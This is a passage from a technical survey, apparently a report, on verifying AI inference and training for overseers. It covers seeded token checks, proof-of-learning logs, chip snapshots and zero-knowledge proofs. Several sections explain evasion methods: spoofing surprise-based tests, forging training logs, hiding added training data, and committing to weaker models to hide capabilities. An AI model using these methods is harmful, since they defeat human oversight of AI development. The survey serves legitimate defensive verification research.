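Token-DiFR addresses that weakness by checking how the provider chose each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the provider and checker generate the noise from the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in honest tests they did more than 98% of the time. Where they differ, the checker calculates how far the provider's token fell short:

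gap = (score + noise of the checker's token) − (score + noise of the provider's token)

The gap is zero when the tokens match. Its average over many tokens shows whether the provider departed from the agreed set-up.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three tested models to check. With 300 tokens, a quantised batch had a larger average gap than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. Reliably detecting that the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits required several thousand tokens. A temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 was still hard to detect with 10,000 tokens when the honest runs used a mixture of hardware. Matching the provider's and checker's hardware solved that problem.

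A simpler test averages how surprising the tokens are and needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted one setting of a quantised model until this average looked normal, which reduced detection almost to chance, but the seeded comparison still worked. A later method from Mei and colleagues counts outliers instead of relying on the average. Karvonen and colleagues did not test that method. Mei and colleagues did not test it against a provider trying to evade it, though they cite other research showing that providers can spoof model fingerprints.

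Token-DiFR works only if the provider accepts the customer's seed and discloses how it adds the noise. At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so an outsider can run the comparison without either. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the reference model's, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference, so their scores are not evidence of cheating. A close match is also limited evidence of honesty, because a provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures.

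#### Letting providers check one another

TOPLOC and DiFR assume that someone trustworthy does the checking. VeriLLM has other providers on the network do it. It divides a model into sections, each held by a group of machines. A publicly verifiable random draw picks one machine in each group to do the work and several to check it. The checkers rerun their section over the complete answer and publish hashes of the results. They find out which of the resulting numbers they must reveal only after publishing the hashes, so a checker that skipped the work will almost certainly be caught and lose its deposit. Requests for inference and checking also look alike, which makes it harder for a provider to be honest only when checking.

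The scheme works only if most checkers across the whole network are honest. Each small group doesn't need an honest majority, because a provider can appeal a rejection to a larger group. Deposits make a Sybil attack on the network-wide majority expensive but not impossible.

The 1.9% false-alarm rate is also a problem. It is about twice the limit in Lin and Zhang's example of wrongful forfeits, although appeals could reverse some of the mistakes. The hardware comparisons used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the rate could be different for others.

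### When the weights are secret

All three methods require the checker to hold the model's weights, which the developer of a commercial model won't hand over. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the check on the provider's premises. The provider publishes a hash of the base model and commits to hashes of its intermediate results as it works. The customer later picks random parts of the computation, and an isolated section of a processor that the provider can't tamper with reruns them and reports only whether the results match. The method covers fine-tuning as well as inference.

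An overseer would still need to know that the hash belongs to an approved model, and to trust the hardware that does the checking.

### The promised model, a listed model or a disguised one

The methods in this section can show with reasonable confidence whether an answer came from the model a customer was promised, if the checker has the reference weights and the provider cooperates. An overseer with a list of approved models can use the same methods when a provider claims to be running one of those models.

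Checking whether an unknown model is on a list of forbidden ones is harder, because the overseer would have to compare the answers with each entry. To use the methods that rerun the model, it would have to keep a working copy of every banned model. LLMmap needs only examples of each model's answers, but it always returns the nearest model in its database, even if the real one is missing. It also tends to return a sibling of the advertised model, which would matter if the law allowed one release and restricted the next.

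A restricted model under another name is even harder to recognise. If the provider has changed only the name, comparing the model's answers with those of the original weights could expose it. After substantial fine-tuning, the answers may no longer match, and a failed match shows only that the model is not the one tested. It could be a disguised copy of a banned model or something harmless. Conversely, a permitted model that someone has slightly fine-tuned for a forbidden purpose may still pass as the original.

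Boniardi and colleagues describe a technique that comes closer to recognising disguised copies. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to give a particular reply to a secret question, and later asks that question of models that may derive from it. The technique comes from research on proving ownership, and the compute network Lilypad has explored it for checking providers. It can work only for models whose developers planted a question, and only while the reply survives any later training. Boniardi and colleagues also consider comparing the meaning of answers. This tolerates differences between GPUs, but it is weak evidence of which model answered, since correct answers from unrelated models will mean much the same thing.

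### An overseer as a customer

An overseer can query a public service without special powers. Zhang and colleagues bought access as ordinary customers, and did not contact the shadow services during the study in case this changed how they behaved. At Mei and colleagues' prices, sending 200 requests to each of 1,000 services would cost less than $160 and require at most about 130 hours on one GPU. On networks that sell answers, an overseer could test the advertised models this way without knowing who owns the machines.

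But most of the alarms might be false. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 services secretly run a different model from the one they advertise, and LLMmap's error rates are the same as in the controlled test. LLMmap would then flag nine or ten of the dishonest services and about 30 honest ones. The overseer would need further evidence before penalising anyone, and even a correctly flagged service might not be running a restricted model.

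A result also applies only to the requests the overseer sent. A service can change its model the next day, or respond differently to requests that look like an audit. The network may send the next customer's prompt to another machine. Repeated queries from ordinary-looking accounts would make evasion harder, but they wouldn't reveal what else the machines were running.

This kind of check does not work for private use. If someone rents a whole machine, loads a restricted model and keeps its answers to themselves, an overseer has no service to query. The same is true when someone is training a model, because they may have nothing to offer customers until the forbidden training is finished.

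## Proof-of-learning and training logs

A training run gives an overseer no answers to test, but developers save checkpoints as they go. Someone who has only copied the finished model doesn't have these checkpoints. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) used this difference to let people prove that they trained a model. A developer could show a court that a stolen model was theirs, and a customer who pays strangers to train a model could check that they did so.

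### What the log contains

A proof-of-learning log has four parts:

- the model's weights, saved every *k* steps from the start of training to the end
- a list of the training examples used at each step
- a signature of those examples (in practice a hash), so that the trainer can't substitute others later
- the settings, such as the model's structure, the optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights) and the learning rate, which controls how large those changes are

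The trainer encrypts the log so only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief's republished copy would have a later timestamp. Trainers with private data can first publish signatures of their training examples and hand over the examples only when the verifier asks.

Weights take up most of the space in a training log. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights is about 140 gigabytes. A log with 200 checkpoints would be 28 terabytes and take 26 days to upload at 100 megabits per second. Including the optimiser's data, as Shavit advises, would triple the log's size for Adam. Hashes would be far smaller, but Jia and colleagues couldn't use them in place of the weights because their method, unlike Verde, doesn't make replays match exactly. In a joint run like Agora, where each machine holds only one stage of the model, no contributor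 could produce a complete log, so it would have to come from the organiser's servers.

### Replaying part of the run

The verifier begins with the first set of weights. Training usually starts from random numbers, so these weights should pass a statistical test of randomness. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a valid log of its own. The verifier then goes through the log one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time:

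1. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
2. Select the *Q* largest movements.
3. For each one, load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the next *k* steps with the logged examples and settings.
4. Compare the result with the next logged checkpoint, and reject the log if the distance between them is greater than a tolerance, *δ*.

The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest runs on different hardware, but much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models.

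Jia and colleagues tested whether a repeated training run ends up closer to the original model than an unrelated model would. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the new model ended up about 96% as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. When they replayed single steps from logged checkpoints, the difference was only about 0.1% of that distance. Settings that make GPU operations more repeatable lowered the whole-run figure to 57%, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Replaying from just one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, still kept the difference well below that of an unrelated model.

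Checking the largest weight changes first saves effort, and Jia and colleagues also expected it to expose cheating. Honest training mostly changes the weights in small steps. If a thief briefly trains a new model and then attaches the stolen one to the end of the log, the weights jump suddenly. In the experiments, this jump was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, so checking the largest change in each epoch found it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have found it only one time in 390.

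Testing the starting weights blocks a simpler fraud, in which the thief claims the stolen model was a lucky random start. ResNet-20's weights no longer passed as random after an average of seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing.

With *k* = 10 and *Q* = 5, the verifier repeats 50 of the 390 steps in each epoch, or 13% of the run. By Jia and colleagues' formula, the repeated steps would use practically every training example at least once over 200 epochs, so the trainer would have to disclose nearly all of the data. A single-epoch run would expose about 13% of its data.

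An honest log also has to pass every check. Five checks in each of 200 epochs make 1,000 checks, and if an honest step passes 99.9% of the time, the whole log passes only 37% of the time. The verifier therefore has a strong reason to choose a generous tolerance.

### How false logs passed

Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible log would take at least as much computing as training the model. They couldn't prove this and presented it as a conjecture, supported by experiments that went back 50 steps.

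The same year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, by R. Zhang, J. Liu and colleagues, described forged logs that took less computation to produce than training. All seven members of the original team then re-examined their method with other researchers in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that the 2021 attack worked only under favourable settings, such as checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of 10%. The attack failed when they made both the interval and the tolerance ten times smaller. The verifier chooses these settings, so it could have blocked the attack. But Fang and colleagues also found forgeries that took much less computation and worked across different settings, and traced them to two faulty assumptions.

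Proof-of-learning assumed that a fixed tolerance could separate honest noise from fraud. The amount of noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training, so a tolerance loose enough to accept every honest step is too loose for many of them. Fang and colleagues exploited this with a forgery that passed even when the verifier replayed the whole log. By their estimates, honest training between checkpoints 100 steps apart takes as much computing as about 300 forward passes, while forging it takes about one with their attack and at least 44 with the least demanding version of the 2021 attack.

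The other assumption was that the largest movements represent the whole log. Checking only those movements is enough only if a false step anywhere in the log guarantees a false step among them, and selecting by size doesn't guarantee that. A forger who knows the rule can also predict which movements the verifier will replay. When the verifier checked five per epoch, Fang and colleagues could always make those five genuine and forge the rest. Random selection is harder to predict but can easily miss a single jump.

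Neither forgery disproved the conjecture about working backwards, because both produced false logs that passed the check, and the conjecture is about how hard it is to construct a valid one. Fang and colleagues also looked for a way to reach a stolen model's exact weights through genuine training steps using little compute. Reordering the training data didn't work, because no single example moved the new model closer to the stolen one. Specially designed data did little better. The researchers believe that no such method exists yet for deep neural networks, but ruling one out would require solving open problems in learning theory. They conclude that nobody can currently prove this kind of verification secure.

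Fang and colleagues propose a partial repair that makes the tolerance depend on the size of the movement. The verifier accepts a replay only if the replayed and logged movements differ by less than the size of the smaller one. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they don't claim that it would stop new ones.

### Comparing rival claims

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, consider the weakness in replay-based checks still unfixed. They also broke a newer scheme that looks only for statistical patterns in the logged weights. They argue that designers have relied too much on intuition, and try instead to identify what all forged logs must have in common.

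Chang and colleagues argue that the path a model takes during real training contains much more information about its training data than a forged path does. The verifier can test this without seeing the original data. It generates artificial examples that would push a model along the logged path, trains new models on them and measures how well these models handle real test examples. If several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose log leads to the most accurate new models. Chang and colleagues report that the method resisted the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes and worked better with larger models and more complex data.

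The analysis of proof-of-learning assumes that a forger can't train the model with less compute than its owner used unless they use the stolen copy, and can't find data that produces a chosen change in the weights with less compute than an ordinary training step. These assumptions are reasonable for a thief, who has no reason to use more compute on a forgery than on honest training, but little follows from them about someone with another motive. The method also needs an honest verifier, such as a court or patent office, and rival claimants to compare. On a rental network, a provider may be the only person with a log for the model, which would leave an overseer with nothing to compare it with.

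### Making forgery unprofitable

A market can rely on weaker evidence than a court, because it only has to make false logs unprofitable. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme based on this principle, intended mainly to let blockchains reward useful training instead of pointless puzzles.

Zhao and colleagues' protocol divides training into stages and sets the random seed for each, so the trainer can't choose the order of the examples. After each stage, the trainer saves the weights and records their hash. A verifier picks stages at random only after all the hashes are public. The trainer then reveals the weights before and after each selected stage, and the verifier reruns the stage and expects exactly the same weights. This removes the tolerance that earlier forgeries exploited, but honest trainers can again fail the check if their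 GPUs round differently from the verifier's. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest high precision and a very small tolerance, but they ran their experiments on a single computer with one RTX 4090.

If a verifier checks 50 of 1,000 stages, a single forged stage has at least a 95% chance of escaping that verifier. Forging it still loses money on average if the reward for training is twice its cost, as in the experiments. The forgery saves 0.1% of the cost but, in the basic version of the scheme, carries a 5% risk of losing the reward, an average loss equal to 10% of the cost. No deposit is therefore needed to deter it.

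The verifier's dilemma arises here too. TrueBit addresses it by planting wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues instead have the trainer run some stages with an alternative seed, also set by the protocol, and keep those stages secret until the verifier has reported. Verifiers earn a reward for each one they identify, and the stages are just as useful for training as the others. In tests on small image classifiers, each verifier took 6.1% of the training time to check an honest run, or about 30% in total for the five verifiers used.

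Like Lin and Zhang's guarantee, this one covers only cheating to save computation. A trainer who wants to hide what a stage contained might well accept a 95% chance of success. Zhao and colleagues also assume that trainers and verifiers don't collude. They suggest that anonymity makes collusion less likely because a trainer can't tell who the verifier is. But on a network where keys are free, the same party may well be both trainer and verifier under different keys.

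### Which data went into the model

An overseer who wants to know whether a model was trained on computer attacks, for example, needs evidence about the training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests for this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier looks for signs that the declared data produced the declared weights.

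Their main test uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. For each example, the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, memorisation was highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example, and then faded. A genuine log therefore shows a peak at the expected checkpoint for each segment of data, which invented checkpoints lack. If a trainer joins two runs, the later checkpoints show no lasting memorisation of the data from before the join. The test can also estimate the largest share of a segment that the trainer could have skipped. It reliably distinguished complete segments from those missing as little as 5% of their data.

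The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Measuring it takes relatively little compute because the verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the data. Choi and colleagues' new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training when run on 1% of the examples. For a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the tests would still occupy one H100 GPU for about 1,500 days at the speed Shavit assumes, not counting any replays.

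A separate safeguard stops trainers from choosing data afterwards to fit the weights they already have. The trainer hashes the whole dataset to derive a random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Any change to the data therefore changes both. This matters because Choi and colleagues try to detect false accounts of training even when the trainer uses any feasible amount of computation to produce them, while proof-of-learning only has to defeat forgeries that take less computation than training. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics and don't claim to have proved them secure.

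The tests are weakest at detecting data left out of the log, which is where an overseer would most want to use them. A trainer who used forbidden text would presumably omit it, and the memorisation test can't examine text that the verifier doesn't have. In the simulations, that test failed to detect data that the team secretly added to one of the 18 segments. Replaying the segment did expose the addition, both when the team added 50% more of the same kind of text and when it added 5% more data in the form of computer code. The verifier could identify which segment to replay because the weights had moved unusually far in it. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected.

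The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody can fix the data in advance. The verifier also needs hardware that can replay parts of the run and permission to see the weights and data. A developer might give a regulator that permission, but an anonymous customer has little reason to grant it.

### The trainer who would rather say nothing

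The owner of a stolen model and the worker who wants to be paid both produce a log because they want credit for the training, and they don't get it if the log is missing or unconvincing. Someone who has trained a restricted model wants no credit and can decline to produce a log, which leaves the verifier with nothing to check.

A valid log for a permitted model is evidence that the trainer trained that model, but an overseer also needs to know that the trainer trained nothing else. Shavit makes this point about companies that might publish hashed logs of their large runs. A proof-of-learning log also doesn't show which machine did the work, because its tolerance is designed to let a verifier replay the run on different hardware. The timestamp records when the trainer published the log, which may be long after the training. Without further evidence, the owners of two machines could both use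 the same log to account for what their machines did in a given week.

Proof-of-learning guards against people who claim work they didn't do, whereas an overseer has to worry about people who did the work, have the true log and want to pass off a restricted run as something harmless. Shavit notes that such a person might gladly pay twice the cost of training to avoid detection. Shavit defines this problem and considers it strictly harder than proof-of-learning, but doesn't solve it.

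Logs could still help enforce a compute threshold that applies to a model's whole history. A model that starts from existing weights needs a log for those weights too, so an overseer could in principle follow the chain of logs back and add up the compute used at each stage. This works only if every earlier developer kept a log. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If an honest log passes verification 95% of the time, a chain of ten honest logs passes about 60% of the time.

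#### Snapshots from the chip

Shavit's 2023 design tries to make unreported training runs detectable by having the chip create part of the evidence. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory and records a hash that the owner can't alter. The owner must later supply a training transcript for each snapshot, containing the data, settings and checkpoints that led to it. A missing transcript is a warning sign, as is one that fails the verifier's tests, some of which the verifier could keep secret. Owners would have to keep transcripts of small runs too, because the verifier can't tell from a fragment of the weights how large the run was.

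The rules would also require starting weights to come from a known random generator, so that an owner couldn't report one long run as several short ones. Checks would run on isolated computers that both sides trust, to protect trade secrets.

Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips to read their records, confirm their serial numbers and look for tampering. Suppose an owner has 1,000 H100s and uses 82 of them for a year on a forbidden run of 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, an inspection covering the past month has about a 7.7% chance of picking a chip that holds evidence. After 29 inspections, the chance of having missed them all is down to 10%. Shavit's figures for other cases, also for a 90% chance of detection, show how the work grows with the number of chips:

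| Size of forbidden run | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year among 1,000 chips | Among 100,000 chips | Among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4,030 | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

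For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit separately estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

All of these figures depend on a complete list of chips. If the 82 machines doing the forbidden work aren't on the list, inspectors have no chance of finding them, however many others they visit. Shavit therefore proposes an international directory that tracks each data-centre chip from the factory to its current owner and is updated at every resale. Even a complete directory wouldn't be enough, because many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Governments may also be unable to locate those chips. The firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some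 chips from the snapshots. The guarantee would cover only the chips that their owner allowed the overseer to monitor.

The directory needs a serial number, an owner and an address, but on a permissionless network an inspector would have only a public key. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, but that works only if the overseer knows who is refusing. A key that stops responding may belong to someone hiding a training run or to someone who has sold their computer. The directory could include the B200s that Covenant-72B's participants needed, but not the consumer cards in most of Agora's machines.

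## Cryptographic proofs of inference and training

Forged training logs passed because the verifier had to tolerate small differences and replayed only part of the run. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle avoid both problems. It is a short file that anyone can check to confirm that a computation gave a certain result, without seeing private data such as the model's weights. Checking it requires neither the model nor the hardware that ran it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the systems that do this for AI and measures their overhead.

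### From a computation to a proof

The prover, who may be a provider or a developer, first rewrites the model as a long list of equations between whole numbers. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap round when they reach it, like hours on a clock. Models normally use numbers with decimal points, so most provers convert these numbers to integers or fixed-point numbers before writing the equations. The prover then has to show that it knows values for all the intermediate results that satisfy every equation.

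Next, the prover commits to the weights and the intermediate results. Like a hash, these commitments fix a whole table of numbers, but they also let the prover reveal a value calculated from the table and prove that the value is correct.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where semicolons separate the rows:

A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), C = (19, 22; 43, 50)

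The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies each matrix by them instead of multiplying A by B:

B × (2, 3) = (28, 38)

A × (28, 38) = (104, 236)

C × (2, 3) = (104, 236)

The last two lines match, so the verifier accepts. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last line would end in 239. That false claim could pass only if the second random number were 0, which has a one in two billion chance if the verifier picks from two billion numbers. This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, saves no work on matrices this small. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes about 50 million multiplications, while repeating the product takes about 69 billion.

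The verifier still has to read all three matrices. The sumcheck protocol removes that need by using the fact that every entry of C is a sum, such as 19 = 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. The prover draws one straight line through 1 and 2 and another through 5 and 7, which gives *a*(*x*) = 1 + *x* and *b*(*x*) = 5 + 2*x*. It sends the verifier their product, *g*(*x*) = 5 + 7*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>. The verifier then takes three steps:

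1. Check that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
2. Pick a random *x*, say 3, and calculate *g*(3) = 44.
3. Ask the prover to open its commitments at *x* = 3, which gives *a*(3) = 4 and *b*(3) = 11, and check that 4 × 11 = 44.

A prover who claims 20 must send a different curve to pass the first step. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points, so a random *x* almost certainly exposes the false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms needs 12 rounds. Practical systems also mask the values they open. They can derive the random numbers from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, which lets anyone check the proof later.

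Some steps in a model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums and products. For these, the prover uses a public table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair in the computation appears in it. A table for a function of one 16-bit number needs only 65,536 rows.

### What proofs cost

Developers report the following speeds for their own systems, according to Xia and colleagues. The hardware and security levels differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

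| System | What it proves | Model | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes | One A100 |
| DeepProve | A whole generated answer | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens a minute | Server without a GPU |
| Attestable | Inference | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | One H100 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes | One A100 |

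VeriLoRA covers low-rank fine-tuning, a relatively easy kind of training to prove because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Even so, proving a 1,000-step job that takes about four minutes to run could take 69 hours.

Xia and colleagues also ran several systems themselves. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM took 47.8 seconds to prove one of the 32 layers for a 2,048-token prompt, or about 25 minutes for the whole model. VeriLoRA took 38 to 327 seconds per step, depending on the model and input length.

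The survey's ratios of proving time to plain execution time are harder to interpret. For one layer, it gives 249 for 2,048 tokens and 341 for 1,024. But the 2,048-token proof takes 47.8 seconds, so a ratio of 249 implies a plain execution time of 0.19 seconds, which is about what an A100 needs for all 32 layers. If the plain execution time does cover all 32 layers, proving a full pass takes about 8,000 times as long as running it. The survey's ratios for fine-tuning, 5,000 to 11,100, are probably too high. The highest implies that an A100 can finish a step in 0.02 seconds, several times faster than its maximum speed allows. VeriLoRA reports a slowdown of about 1,000 times, which is more plausible.

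These costs are too high for an inference market to prove every answer. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, proving a million tokens costs about $220 with zkLLM and about $10 with Attestable, whereas BeeNet pays owners 5.6 cents for a million tokens. A market could ask for proofs of a few random jobs if providers had committed to their intermediate results in advance. Xia and colleagues list this approach, "commit first, prove later", among the field's open problems.

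Verifying a proof can also be slow. VeriLoRA's proofs took 12 to 47 seconds to verify, much longer than the fine-tuning step itself. An overseer with the weights, the data and a suitable GPU could repeat the step instead, so the proof is useful mainly when the trainer won't share the weights or data.

#### Where the time goes

AI chips are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many provers use numbers about 256 bits long, and newer systems use 31 to 64 bits. Until recently, provers also did not use the GPU's matrix units.

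The prover must also account for every intermediate value, and together these take up far more space than the model. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because it handles one layer at a time. Committing to this data is also slow. For a table of 268 million numbers, the commitment and its proof take 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

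Memory requirements could exclude many machines on a permissionless network. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-weight model needed 39.9 gigabytes of GPU memory for a step with 2,048 tokens, more than the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090. With 512 tokens, it needed 18.5 gigabytes. DeepProve used 260 gigabytes of system RAM to prove a 1,024-token prompt on a model with only 270 million weights.

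There is no single bottleneck to remove. Opening commitments took 47% of VeriLoRA's time with 64-token inputs but 26% with 2,048. Four software changes to zkLLM, some of which sped it up while others slowed it down, left the total at 29 seconds.

### Certifying a score instead of a training run

Proofs of training usually cover the whole process, showing that the final model came from applying the training procedure to the data and a random seed (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, 2025). Proving training is harder than proving inference because, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes, calculating weight changes and randomly selecting examples greatly enlarge the set of equations. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. A later system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove one training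 step for an image classifier with 10 million weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving a result of training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and reveals the test sequences only after the trainer commits to the weights. The trainer then runs the model on them and proves the model's score.

An accepted proof shows that the committed weights, in a declared architecture, reach a stated score on specified sequences. It doesn't show how the trainer produced the weights, what data the training used or how much compute it took.

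The computation needed therefore doesn't depend on the length of training. For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, with verification taking less than half a second. These figures are sums of benchmarks of individual operations on synthetic data, with some values estimated by interpolation, rather than timings of a complete proof for a real model.

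This order of events would help with capability tests, because a developer can't prepare a model for questions the auditor hasn't yet revealed. But the protocol guards against trainers who exaggerate what a model can do. A developer hiding a dangerous capability wants a low score and could commit to a weaker model than the one in use.

### A blueprint for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued in June 2026 that a developer could prove facts about pre-training, the long first stage of training, while adding about 2% to 10% to its cost. They contrast this with an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their design is so much cheaper mainly because it proves only random samples of the run:

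1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the data and the initial weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A device that the auditor installs on the cables between servers separately hashes the traffic.
3. Once all these hashes are final, the auditor picks random steps and values. The developer reruns the relevant part of the training and proves that the values follow from the declared procedure and match the hashes.

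The proof covers the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding. Freivalds' algorithm can reject honest results in this arithmetic because the two calculations it compares add numbers in different orders and so can round differently. The auditor instead checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99<sup>4605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>.

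A developer could also commit in advance to a maximum number of operations. Each proof would add the operations in its step to a running total and fail if the total exceeded the limit. Understating the work should be detectable. A larger model wouldn't match the shape of the committed weights, extra steps would show up in the network traffic, and extra training data would be missing from the committed dataset. If a developer secretly used ten times the declared data, two random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it. Detecting 10% more data with the same probability would take 49 checks.

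Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete training step for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost $14,000. For a 100,000-step run costing $100 million, they suggest an audit with only ten such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones, which would cost $326,000. Sampling lowers the cost but weakens coverage, since an auditor who samples 1,000 of the 100,000 steps has only a 1% chance of picking a particular false step.

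#### What exists so far

The only end-to-end measurement is of the slowdown from making training repeatable to the last bit. On a 7-billion-weight Llama model and eight H100s, this added 1.6% to the time per step with short sequences and 8.2% with long ones. The figures for proving overhead are estimates that assume about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, although the true number could be between 50 and 150. They also assume a proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede may be optimistic. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

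The blueprint lists 13 open problems, including these:

- Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step for a language model in its native floating-point arithmetic. The goal is to do it for a model with a million weights, and a fundamental obstacle would mean redesigning the protocol.
- Repeatable training slows one important operation, the backward pass through the model's attention layers, by 23% to 82%. The target is under 5%.
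- There is no stable rule for matching the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model, and the cable device can't see traffic between GPUs in the same server.
- Random hardware faults, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, could look like cheating or provide cover for it.
- The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

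Even a finished version would suit a data centre far better than a rental network, because the auditor needs access to the cables and the developer has to store 81 terabytes of weights for every 100 steps. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is similarly optimistic about data centres, but one scheme it describes would require special verification hardware inside them. Cankaya prefers to examine evidence on isolated computers and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature.

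### The statement inside the proof

A valid proof establishes only the statement its designer encoded. Xia and colleagues cite an attack on proofs of inference that violates the assumption that a model's size determines how much work it does. The provider keeps the expected architecture and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof remains valid. A customer can guard against this by requiring the commitment to match weights they already know.

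Some proofs can help determine whether a workload is permitted. An overseer with a list of approved models could accept a proof that one of them produced a given answer. A proof that a run used fewer than *N* operations could help enforce a compute threshold, although such thresholds cover a model's whole training history. The blueprint doesn't yet establish where the initial weights came from, so a developer could start from a heavily trained model and prove only the remaining training.

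How much the overseer learns also depends on the design. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally don't hide the training procedure, because the verification program contains it. Developers may dislike this, but it helps an overseer judge whether the procedure is allowed. The blueprint keeps the procedure private, so the overseer learns only the claims that the developer agreed to prove.

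Other rules depend on facts or judgements from outside the computation, such as whether a use of a model is fraudulent. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can handle every check that relies on an outside source, even if the verifier has much more time than the computation took. Such a method becomes possible if the source signs its answers. For example, a regulator could sign licences for particular models, and a provider could prove that it had run a licensed model without revealing which one. Everyone would then have to trust the regulator to sign correctly and protect its key.

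Like a training log, a proof that a permitted job ran doesn't show whether anything else ran on the card. An operation count doesn't show which card did the work or when.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (ICML 2026) proposes a direct way to verify that no forbidden training is taking place. The method would check whether a data centre's workloads are compartmentalised, a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. Developers could keep running inference and would not have to reveal confidential information. But the check applies to a data centre, and in an anonymous network the overseer has no complete set of machines to check.

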